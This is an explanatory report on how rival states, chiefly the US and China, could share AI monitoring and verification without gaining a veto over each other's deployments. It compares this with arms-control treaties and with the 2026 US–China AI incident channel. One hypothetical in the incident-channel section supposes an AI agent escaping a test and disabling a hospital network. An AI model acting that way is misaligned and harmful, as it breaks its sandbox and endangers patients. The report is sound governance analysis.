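# Sharing AI monitoring with rival states without giving them a veto over deployment

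## What it means to monitor a rival's AI without a veto

Monitoring without a veto is an arrangement in which rival states let each other see part of their work on artificial intelligence, while each keeps the final decision on what it trains and deploys. The rivals in most proposals are the United States and China. They have no treaty of this kind, but they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Researchers have proposed going much further, up to giving foreign inspectors read-only access to AI companies. They usually explain in some detail what an observer would see, but much less often what the observer could do about it.

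### A 30-day example

Suppose a company in State A has built a model that finds security holes in software better than nearly any human expert. Under an agreement with its rival, State B, A's government sends B's government a notice thirty days before the model goes into use. The notice covers who built the model, what it is for, who will have access, and how it scored on a set of tests that the two sides chose in advance. During those thirty days, B can ask how A ran the tests, object in writing, patch the software in its power grid, and warn its banks. On day 30, A decides whether to launch, and it can do so over B's objection.

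The countries, the model and the 30 days in the example are invented, but ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a US executive order that took steps toward 30 days of voluntary oversight before a model's deployment. Under that arrangement a company shows its model to its own government, whereas in the example a government shows evidence to its main competitor, which has every reason to use what it learns for other purposes.

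A company trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running it, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists, reported that the compute used to train the most capable models had doubled roughly every six months over the previous decade, and that one firm, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Many monitoring schemes start with chips because large clusters are hard to hide and few companies can supply the chips.

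Deployment means putting a trained model to use. In public deployment, customers get access. In internal deployment, the company keeps the model to itself and has it write code or help build the next model. In governmental deployment, a ministry, an intelligence service or an army gets it. This last kind is presumably the one B most wants to know about and the one A is least willing to reveal. The effect of the 30-day clock depends heavily on which kinds of deployment start it. If only a public launch counts, A's company could use the model on its own research for a year, and A's army could use it too, without B ever receiving a notice. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* closes part of this gap with an example rule that also covers internal-only deployment.

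Publishing a model's weights differs from other public deployments because A cannot reverse it. A month's notice is therefore more valuable to B before an open release than before the launch of a service that A could later switch off. Chinese companies have typically published their weights, but *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes Beijing as moving toward closed weights and approved users for its most capable models.

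### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring produces information, and verification means using that information to judge whether a claim is true or a promise has been kept. Scher (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, defined verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise described verification as a check on whether all parties follow the rules.

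In the 30-day example, B can try to verify that A gave notice on time, ran the agreed tests on the same model it later deployed, and reported the scores honestly. A made no promise to deploy only safe models, so B has to judge for itself whether the model is dangerous, using evidence that may be honest but inconclusive.

Monitoring is also technically difficult because, according to the UN brief, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and current methods for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything about them to another party. The facts a state could check now or soon are more external: how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and inference, roughly where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. On-site inspectors would not solve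 this problem by themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools.

### Where a veto begins

The table below lists the range of powers an observer can hold, in rough order of strength, and applies each to the 30-day example. Real agreements could combine them or skip some.

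| Power that B holds | What it means in practice | Can B stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | A tells B when something has gone wrong | No |
| Regular data | A sends agreed figures on a schedule, or test scores before a launch | No |
| Inspection | B's experts examine sites, machines or records | No |
| Demand for explanation | A must answer B's questions | No, unless the clock stops until B is satisfied |
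| Publication of findings | B may tell the world what it found | No, though publicity can make a launch costly |
| Approval before deployment | A may launch only if B agrees | Yes, by legal right |
| Remote off-switch | B can disable the chips or the model | Yes, by technical means |

B gains a veto at the approval row. The rows above it give B information or a voice, and the two rows at the bottom give B control. But an agreement's wording can turn a lesser power into a veto without anyone calling it one, and the entry on explanations is the easiest example. A requirement that A answer B's questions within ten days gives B a right to answers. If the agreement also bars A from launching while B considers any answer inadequate, B can block the launch forever by staying dissatisfied.

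A reasonable test of whether a condition gives B a veto is whether A can meet it without B's consent. The reference case in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* is an agreement under which neither country may start a training run above a certain size unless it declares the run in advance and accepts monitoring. This is closer to a filing requirement than a ban, since A can always declare the run and let the monitors in. It would become a veto only if the monitors could block a run by refusing to turn up.

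In an example from Baker and colleagues that is harder to classify, states might need to verify that powerful models go into wide use only after someone has evaluated their risks to international security and found them manageable. Whether B has a veto depends on who makes that judgment. If A's own testing institute does, B only checks A's work. If a joint panel does and B's members can block its decision, B has a veto. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raises the same problem less obviously. Its example rule requires a system to be on an approved list before deployment, possibly after passing a standard set of tests that the parties could update over time. A controls whether its system qualifies if the passing score is fixed, but loses at least some of that control if B can help raise the score.

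A notification requirement can also become a permission requirement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers confirm the notice before granting access to large numbers of chips. The Board adds that this could enable a licensing system. Under such a system, a rival state would have a veto if it could withhold a licence.

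The off-switch at the bottom of the table needs no licence or panel, and fear of such a switch already affects how China sees Western verification technology. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces Chinese scepticism partly to 2025, when US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

A state's own government can also hold a veto over deployment. MacCarthy argues that the United States already runs a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide which American models reach the public, and that China could easily adapt its existing pre-deployment review of AI-generated content to restrict models on safety grounds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* would have Congress vote on certain uses of AI by the US government. None of these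 powers to stop a deployment gives Beijing a say over American models or Washington a say over Chinese ones, so a state can strictly control AI at home and still refuse any foreign veto.

### Four questions for any proposal

Labels such as "oversight" and "verification" can describe many different arrangements, so it helps to ask the same four questions of every proposal: who sees information, what they see, who judges it, and who can act on it. In the 30-day example, B's government sees a notice and some test scores. It judges them for itself, and A may disagree. Only A can decide whether to go ahead with the launch, but B can adjust its own defences.

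A government can share only what it knows about its own AI developers. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, the state has ample authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to carry it out. If one state sends its rival a notice with little detail, it might therefore be hiding something, or its own officials might know very little.

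B can see anything from a single score to the training records themselves. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that even outside evaluators invited by a company usually get only "black box" access, meaning they can question a model and read its answers but can't examine its weights, algorithms or training data. A rival would probably start with less access than these evaluators get.

A joint body can judge the monitoring results, instead of each side drawing its own conclusions. In the War on the Rocks case, a jointly governed technical secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and requests managed access (a visit under agreed limits) when something looks wrong.

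Proposals give the least detail about who can act on what monitoring finds. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left an international body's powers and decision-making, the distribution of power between nations, and the handling of violations to future work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also ends its analysis at detecting a violation, without specifying the response. That is a fair limit for a technical paper, but it means a reader can't tell from the monitoring design alone whether the resulting treaty would contain a veto, since the same sensor data could lead to a letter of complaint or a shutdown order.

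Some authors firmly take the opposite view and want monitoring tied to restrictions. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous advances in capability, with verification as a key part. Monitoring in such a scheme checks compliance with a limit that both states have accepted, whereas the 30-day example includes a delay but no limit.

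### Legal and de facto vetoes

On day 10 of the example, B has read the test scores and is alarmed. It tells A that if the launch goes ahead, it will cut off exports of a mineral that A's factories need. A still has the legal right to deploy, but if A backs down, B has stopped the deployment about as effectively as a veto clause in a treaty would have.

This is a de facto veto, the power to stop a deployment through threats or technical leverage without a legal right to do so. It is harder to use than a legal veto because a threat is burdensome to carry out and A may decide that B is bluffing, whereas B can invoke a treaty right repeatedly just by sending a letter. However, a legal right to approve A's deployments doesn't help B stop a deployment it never hears about.

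B could make the same threat without a monitoring agreement, but advance notice lets B make it earlier, while A can still give way quietly. It also gives B test scores to justify the threat. Otherwise, B would learn about the model along with everyone else, when A's customers are already using it and a retreat would be humiliating. B can use the month's notice both to patch its power grid and to pressure A. A could limit the pressure by shortening the notice to a few days, but then B would have less time to patch. No notice period seems to avoid this tradeoff entirely.

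### What monitoring alone could be for

The plainest reason for either side to accept monitoring without a veto is that it provides warning. *Proving the Negative* describes reciprocal warning as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities but a useful one, because both sides can continue development and neither gets a damaging surprise. It also says the bargain depends on neither side expecting a temporary lead to last. If a large enough lead would bring a decisive and durable advantage, the leader would lose by giving notice and would have no incentive to join.

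Reassurance requires less evidence than verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the new US–China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement. They may still help in a crisis, but a government that suspects deliberate deception will want evidence it can check.

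Monitoring can check whether a state is keeping a promise. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists three functions, which are to detect non-compliance, deter violations, and let honest parties demonstrate their compliance. The promise need not give the other side any say over deployment. For instance, Harack suggests that a state could prove that its civilian computing resources are doing civilian work. Deterrence is the weakest of the three functions here, because if an arrangement only detects violations, a cheater faces little beyond embarrassment and the loss of the other side's cooperation. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in July 2025 that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, though some would require major investment in infrastructure.

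Finally, rivals could learn from each other's accidents and tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, published a case for "AI safety in parallel", under which the two countries share some emerging threats and methods for detecting dangerous capabilities while each keeps its own approach. Its author thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. This kind of sharing needs almost no verification, because if B passes on a test for dangerous behaviour, A can try it and see whether it works.

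### Three approaches to verification

For the purposes that do need proof, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort the methods. The paper, published on 24 November 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary ways of checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the 30-day example, "this model is safe" is a goal, whereas "the model that A deployed on day 30 is the one that produced these scores on day 0" is a claim that B could check.

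"Oversight-based" most naturally means verification by people and institutions, using auditors, inspectors, interviews and records that somebody has a duty to keep. B's experts might watch A's engineers run the agreed tests. They can notice things that nobody thought to write into the agreement, which makes the method attractive but would also worry A.

The term "proof-based" suggests cryptography. In the basic method Harack describes, party A runs agreed code on its private data and shows party B the result in a form that lets B confirm that A used the right code and data, without seeing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this in which each party kept its own data private. The idea has also drawn interest in China, where *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by Dong from Tsinghua University,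 makes the same point about proving to outsiders that an event happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. Harack thinks current commercial tools of this kind are probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but cautions that it might be foolhardy to trust them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

"Infrastructure-based" refers to the chips, power supplies and network links on which A trains and runs its models. The UN brief mentions tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that could sign their own readings remotely. From these readings, B could learn how hard a data centre is working, but not what it is computing. More capable chips could attest to almost any property of a computation, and the brief adds that they might also enforce it. If A accepts such a chip as a source of evidence, A needs to know who can change its instructions,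 because a chip that can block undeclared models could also block declared ones.

Shih and colleagues say these mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Joint work on them may be relatively easy for the two countries to start. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compared the risks of cooperation across several fields of safety research and found that verification mechanisms are among the fields that may be particularly well suited to it.

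## How arms-control treaties separate inspection from the power to stop

Rival states have monitored each other's weapons for decades without gaining a veto over them. This section compares four arrangements: New START, between the United States and Russia; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty; the Treaty on Open Skies; and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections. All except Open Skies check whether a state is keeping to a limit or ban it accepted in advance, so they are stricter than the 30-day example, which sets no limit. Even so, none of the four lets an inspector order a government to stop.

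### New START and the counting of warheads

New START came into force in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads each on deployed missiles and bombers, with separate caps on missiles, bombers and launchers. Within those limits, Article II of the treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), gave each side the right to determine the composition and structure of its own forces, and Article V allowed it to modernise them. If the United States believed that Russia was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries discussed how the treaty was working, but Article V did not require Russia to pause its work during those talks.

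New START let the United States and Russia see a great deal of each other's nuclear forces. Twice a year they exchanged figures, including the number of deployed warheads at each missile and submarine base, and between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile going into storage. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the first year the two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications, including one every time an American heavy bomber left the United States for more than 24 hours, and that each country carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed.

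That quota was an achievement, since Washington and Moscow had failed to agree on a number of yearly inspections in their 1963 test-ban talks. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides the 18 into ten inspections of sites with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight of sites with only non-deployed ones. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host of a Type One inspection declared how many re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted for themselves. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect sensitive information, as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

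The inspectors could not then count the warheads on all the other missiles, look under the covers, or visit any site they liked. If they found too many warheads, they could report it to their government, but the treaty's article on inspections gave them no power to order the missile out of service.

Inspecting only ten missiles a year is much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a small excess. Suppose one side secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and inspectors chose missiles effectively at random. Their chance of picking at least one overloaded missile in a year would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If only 2% of the missiles were overloaded, the chance would fall to about 18%.

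The treaty also had a rule similar to the 30-day notice. Under Article VIII, a side whose actions might look ambiguous had to take steps to reassure the other, such as giving advance information about deployments or increased readiness. The side giving the notice still decided whether to go ahead.

### How New START's monitoring ended

Inspections under New START stopped almost three years before Russia suspended the treaty. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, and could not agree on how to resume them. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia invoked a temporary exemption in the treaty's protocol to keep inspectors out. The United States first accused Russia of breaching the treaty in January 2023, as Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating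 terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) reported. On 28 February, Russia notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications.

The United States responded by withholding information too. It stopped providing updated data in March 2023 and began withholding notifications in June. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called these steps lawful countermeasures. In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step that an injured state takes to press another state to resume its obligations. The United States also proposed an emergency meeting of the consultative commission, but Russia refused, and none of these steps got American inspectors back onto Russian bases.

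Russia said it would stay within the treaty's central limits and keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The United States then had to judge that promise with much less evidence. In its January 2025 report, the US State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits during 2024, but thought it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The department added that inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty without eliminating it. It could not certify that Russia was complying, but it did not find that the violations threatened US national security.

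New START expired on 5 February 2026, although Moscow had offered to keep its main limits. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that extending it would not have benefited the United States because a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Six months later, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two countries (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The treaty still had no successor by mid-November (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026).

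Russia's promise to respect the limits outlasted the inspections by several years. A government can keep to a limit by itself, but every inspection needs the host's cooperation. An AI agreement that consisted only of monitoring would have no limits to keep, so little of it would remain once the host stopped admitting inspectors and sending data.

### The test-ban treaty's shared data

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions and would give all members the same data to check compliance. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Human Wrongs Watch, 2018) explains that the treaty is not yet in force because 44 listed states must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission has nevertheless been running the monitoring network for years.

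Proposition One's *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the plan for that network of 321 stations. Of these, 170 measure vibrations in the ground, 80 measure radioactive material in the air, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 detect sound in the oceans. The host states own and operate the stations under the authority of an international secretariat. The main ground-vibration stations send their readings continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) requires the secretariat to make all data, raw and processed, available to every member, so a small country with no spy satellites would get the same readings as the United States.

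Under the protocol, the member states, not the Data Centre, make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test. The Centre's analysts and software screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and score each event on how well it fits the screening criteria. A state can have the Centre apply that state's own criteria, or even install its own software there. Governments presumably wanted to decide for themselves whether to make such a serious accusation, and some have secret intelligence, which the treaty allows them to combine with the shared readings.

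Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a test could request an inspection, but it could not send its own inspectors. At least 30 of the 51 member states on the Executive Council would have to approve the request. The accuser and the accused could join the discussion but not vote. An abstention would have the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members could prevent an inspection by withholding their support. The treaty sets tight deadlines for the steps that follow a request.

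| Step | Deadline | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state explains the event | 72 hours after the secretariat asks | The accused state |
| The Council votes on the inspection | 96 hours after the accuser's request | At least 30 of 51 members must approve |
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 6 days after the request | The secretariat's head chooses the team |
| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval | A majority of the Council can end the inspection |
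| The inspection finishes | 60 days after approval, or up to 130 with an extension | A majority of the Council must grant the extension |

The inspection team may not include anyone from the accusing or the accused country, and it can search at most 1,000 square kilometres. The accused country can shield unrelated secrets, but not to conceal a violation. The inspectors report facts, and the Council considers whether those facts amount to a breach. A country that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose the right to request inspections. If the accused country did break the ban, the conference of member states could suspend its rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures, or take the case to the United Nations.

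No one has used the inspection procedure in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty because the treaty is not in force. Its sensors are already operating, though, and they detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The UN Security Council, acting outside the treaty, imposed sanctions in response. But a host country can cut off the stations on its territory. In August 2019, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. Even then, stations elsewhere can detect vibrations and radioactive particles that cross borders.

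### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies comes closest to monitoring alone, because it does not restrict what weapons a state may own or where it may put them. Members let each other fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over their territory, and both the observing and the observed state receive copies of the images. According to BITS (2019), a research centre in Berlin, there was little dispute about whether the images were authentic. The original film cameras could show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck.

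The members also avoided competing for better cameras. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty's consultative commission had to certify any new technology, which also had to be commercially available to every member. The commission handled complaints about compliance but did not judge what the photographs meant. A state that saw tanks gathering near a border could ask about them, discuss the pictures with its allies, or move its own forces, but it had no right to make the other state withdraw them.

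In 2019, BITS judged that the Open Skies Treaty was working fairly well despite tension between Russia and the West. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get the assurances it wanted that the remaining members would not pass images of Russia to the United States. The treaty continues without the two rivals that mattered most to it. The same concern would arise in AI monitoring with more than two members, since China would have little reason to send sensitive data to an American ally that might share them with the United States.

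### The IAEA and the UN Security Council

IAEA inspectors mainly check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian reactors and factories to make bombs. They measure the material, compare it with the state's records, and install cameras and seals. The agency's Director General reports their findings to its 35-state Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has broken its commitments and can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The Board can impose some penalties itself, such as suspending technical help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all countries.

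Different bodies handle inspection and enforcement, and the only formal veto applies to enforcement. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, which can protect a violator or its nuclear programme, but no single state can use the veto to shut the programme down.

Years can pass between a finding and a response, as happened with North Korea. It expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

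In June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors declared that Iran was violating its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The Board had not authorised an attack, and Israel had its own reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that the finding caused the attack. Still, the inspectors' lack of enforcement powers did not stop another state from using force on its own.

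The agency is also an awkward model for the United States and China. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states and accept its safeguards voluntarily, at civilian sites they offer for inspection. Its main system was designed to check countries that had given up nuclear weapons. Two equals racing ahead with AI would be unlikely to accept such lopsided terms.

### What an observer can do instead

The mildest remedy is a request for clarification. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that receives one directly from another state has 48 hours to answer. If the accuser goes through the Executive Council and finds the answer inadequate, it can ask again, and then demand a meeting of the Council. The accused state must keep answering, but the procedure does not suspend its other activities in the meantime. The same rule could apply in the 30-day example. State A would have to answer State B within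 48 hours, and the countdown to launch would continue whether or not B was satisfied with the answer.

Publicity can put more pressure on a violator, but treaties differ in how much publicity they allow. A test-ban inspection report, including its account of how well the host cooperated, would go to all members. New START was more restrictive. Under Article VII in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies text, either side could publish its own data and certain overall totals, but needed the other's agreement to publish most of what it had learned. This probably made both sides more willing to share. If state B could publish state A's AI test scores whenever it wanted, A would have a strong incentive to share only vague ones.

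Reciprocal suspension means withholding data from a state that has stopped providing its own. It works only if that state values the data. Russia evidently valued American data less than what it hoped to gain by suspending New START. In AI, the threat would be weakest against the leading state. If its models are far ahead of its rival's, it learns comparatively little from the rival's reports and would lose little if they stopped.

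Withdrawal is the strongest of these remedies and also the most self-defeating, because the observer loses its own access. New START let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the treaty would end three months after the notice. In the 30-day example, a similar clause would take effect far too late to affect the launch that alarmed B, but B could still influence A's later decisions by threatening to withdraw.

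Finally, the observer can use what it learns to protect itself. A country that sees its rival adding missiles can build up its own forces, much as B patches its power grid. Self-protection needs no vote, cooperation or enforcement body, so it is more dependable than the other remedies, as long as a defence exists.

### Warheads and AI models

Treaties need exact rules for what counts and when it starts to count. Under New START, a missile counted from when it first left the factory, and a silo from when its door was installed and closed. A deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry. Negotiators could settle on rules like these because the weapons were large, expensive and few.

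An AI model is far easier to copy than a missile, and its developer can change it every week and sell access to millions of people. An AI agreement would therefore have to define how much change makes a new model. If every update required a notice, B would receive far more than it could usefully read. If only large training runs required one, A could make a model much more capable through many smaller changes without telling B. AI chips are more like missiles, but the same chip can train a weapons model one week and a translation model the next, so a chip count is a much weaker measure of danger than a warhead count.

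Timing is another difficulty. Exchanging figures every six months, with notifications of movements in between, suited arsenals that changed slowly. A six-month-old description of an AI company's models would be badly out of date, and eighteen visits a year might miss most of what the company deployed.

Inspectors can check a missile without interrupting its use, because it sits unused nearly all the time. AI models do work and earn money every day, so delays and inspections have a direct cost, much of which would fall on private companies. Private ownership can also complicate access. Under the test-ban treaty (Centre for International Law text), each government must prevent people on its territory from breaking the ban, but when granting access to inspectors it may take account of constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. An American AI company would probably rely on such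 protections if Chinese inspectors asked for its records.

Nuclear arms control differs from AI monitoring most in how much evidence a state can gather without the other side's help. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, and satellites can photograph missile silos. This is presumably a large part of why the United States could still rule out large-scale Russian cheating after it lost its inspections. Satellites can also detect a very large data centre, but they can't show which model is running inside. AI monitoring would therefore depend much more on the host's cooperation, which broke down under New START.

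Automatic sensors may survive bad relations better than visiting inspectors. The test-ban network has kept operating through years of hostility between its most powerful participants, despite the gaps in Russian data, whereas New START's inspections never resumed after the pandemic. This is some reason to prefer devices in data centres that report automatically. But the comparison overstates their advantage, because earthquake readings reveal few secrets and stations in one country can partly replace those in another. Neither would be true of a device inside an AI company's data centre.

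The precedents are also mostly agreements between Washington and Moscow. China has never had a treaty like New START with the United States, and its government says it will not join nuclear arms-control deals until the two larger powers substantially cut their arsenals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). A country that is behind may see inspection as a way for its stronger rival to find its weaknesses. Chinese officials could well reason the same way about AI if they believed American companies were ahead.

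## The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents

The United States and China have so far agreed to share much less about AI than the parties to New START shared about missiles. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is the only AI monitoring they have agreed on. It is also the least intrusive kind, because each government would choose what to send.

### From the first talks to Shenzhen

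The idea of an emergency line for AI predates 2026. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in California in November 2023, and their officials held a first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the incoming Trump team showed little interest in continuing the dialogue.

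Interest returned in spring 2026 because of Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Mythos alarmed both governments, and American officials began exploring an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed the two leaders' agreement to hold talks between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a narrower aim, a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The May visit produced no formal arrangement for reporting incidents.

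Bessent proposed what he called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to renegotiate those controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Chinese summary of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not mention the proposal.

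Xi visited Washington later that week. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the two leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, and he described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

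Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, the main AI result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Late-November reports of the meeting, such as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, mention no operating rules for the incident channel and no separate session of the dialogue. It is therefore unclear whether the exchange promised for November amounted to more than the leaders' conversation.

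### The American and Chinese accounts

Each government has published only one sentence about the channel. According to the U.S. fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese sentence, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents".

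The surrounding sentences differ a little more. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Beijing called its side of the arrangement the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

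A bigger disagreement is over where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing it (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two governments could still exchange warnings about accidents, but this disagreement would make it harder to build anything larger on the channel.

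Between 20 September and the summit, the wording changed from the notification mechanism Bessent had proposed to the communication channel the leaders agreed on. This change may matter more than the argument over names. A notification mechanism suggests that a government has to report certain events, while a communication channel could be just a phone line that either side may use or ignore. Bessent's November description, "alerting each other", is closer to the first reading, but neither published sentence contains a duty to report.

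The governments treated military crises more formally. At the same summit, they agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### From a company's computers to a foreign government

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, escapes from a test at a company in State A and disables a hospital network in State B. B's government would receive a useful warning only if several people in State A did things that no rule currently requires.

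The company has to notice that its agent got out, connect this with the trouble at the hospital, and then tell its own government. No US federal law specifically requires that report. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that some states have passed incident-reporting laws, but that two federal bills, one on AI incident reporting and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits AI companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to report to regulators and sets no deadlines. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of AI-related breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, so somebody else would have to make its recommendations binding.

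Even if a report arrived, the US government would need people who could assess it. Lee and Hedlin write that the main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models last year, while British developers released one.

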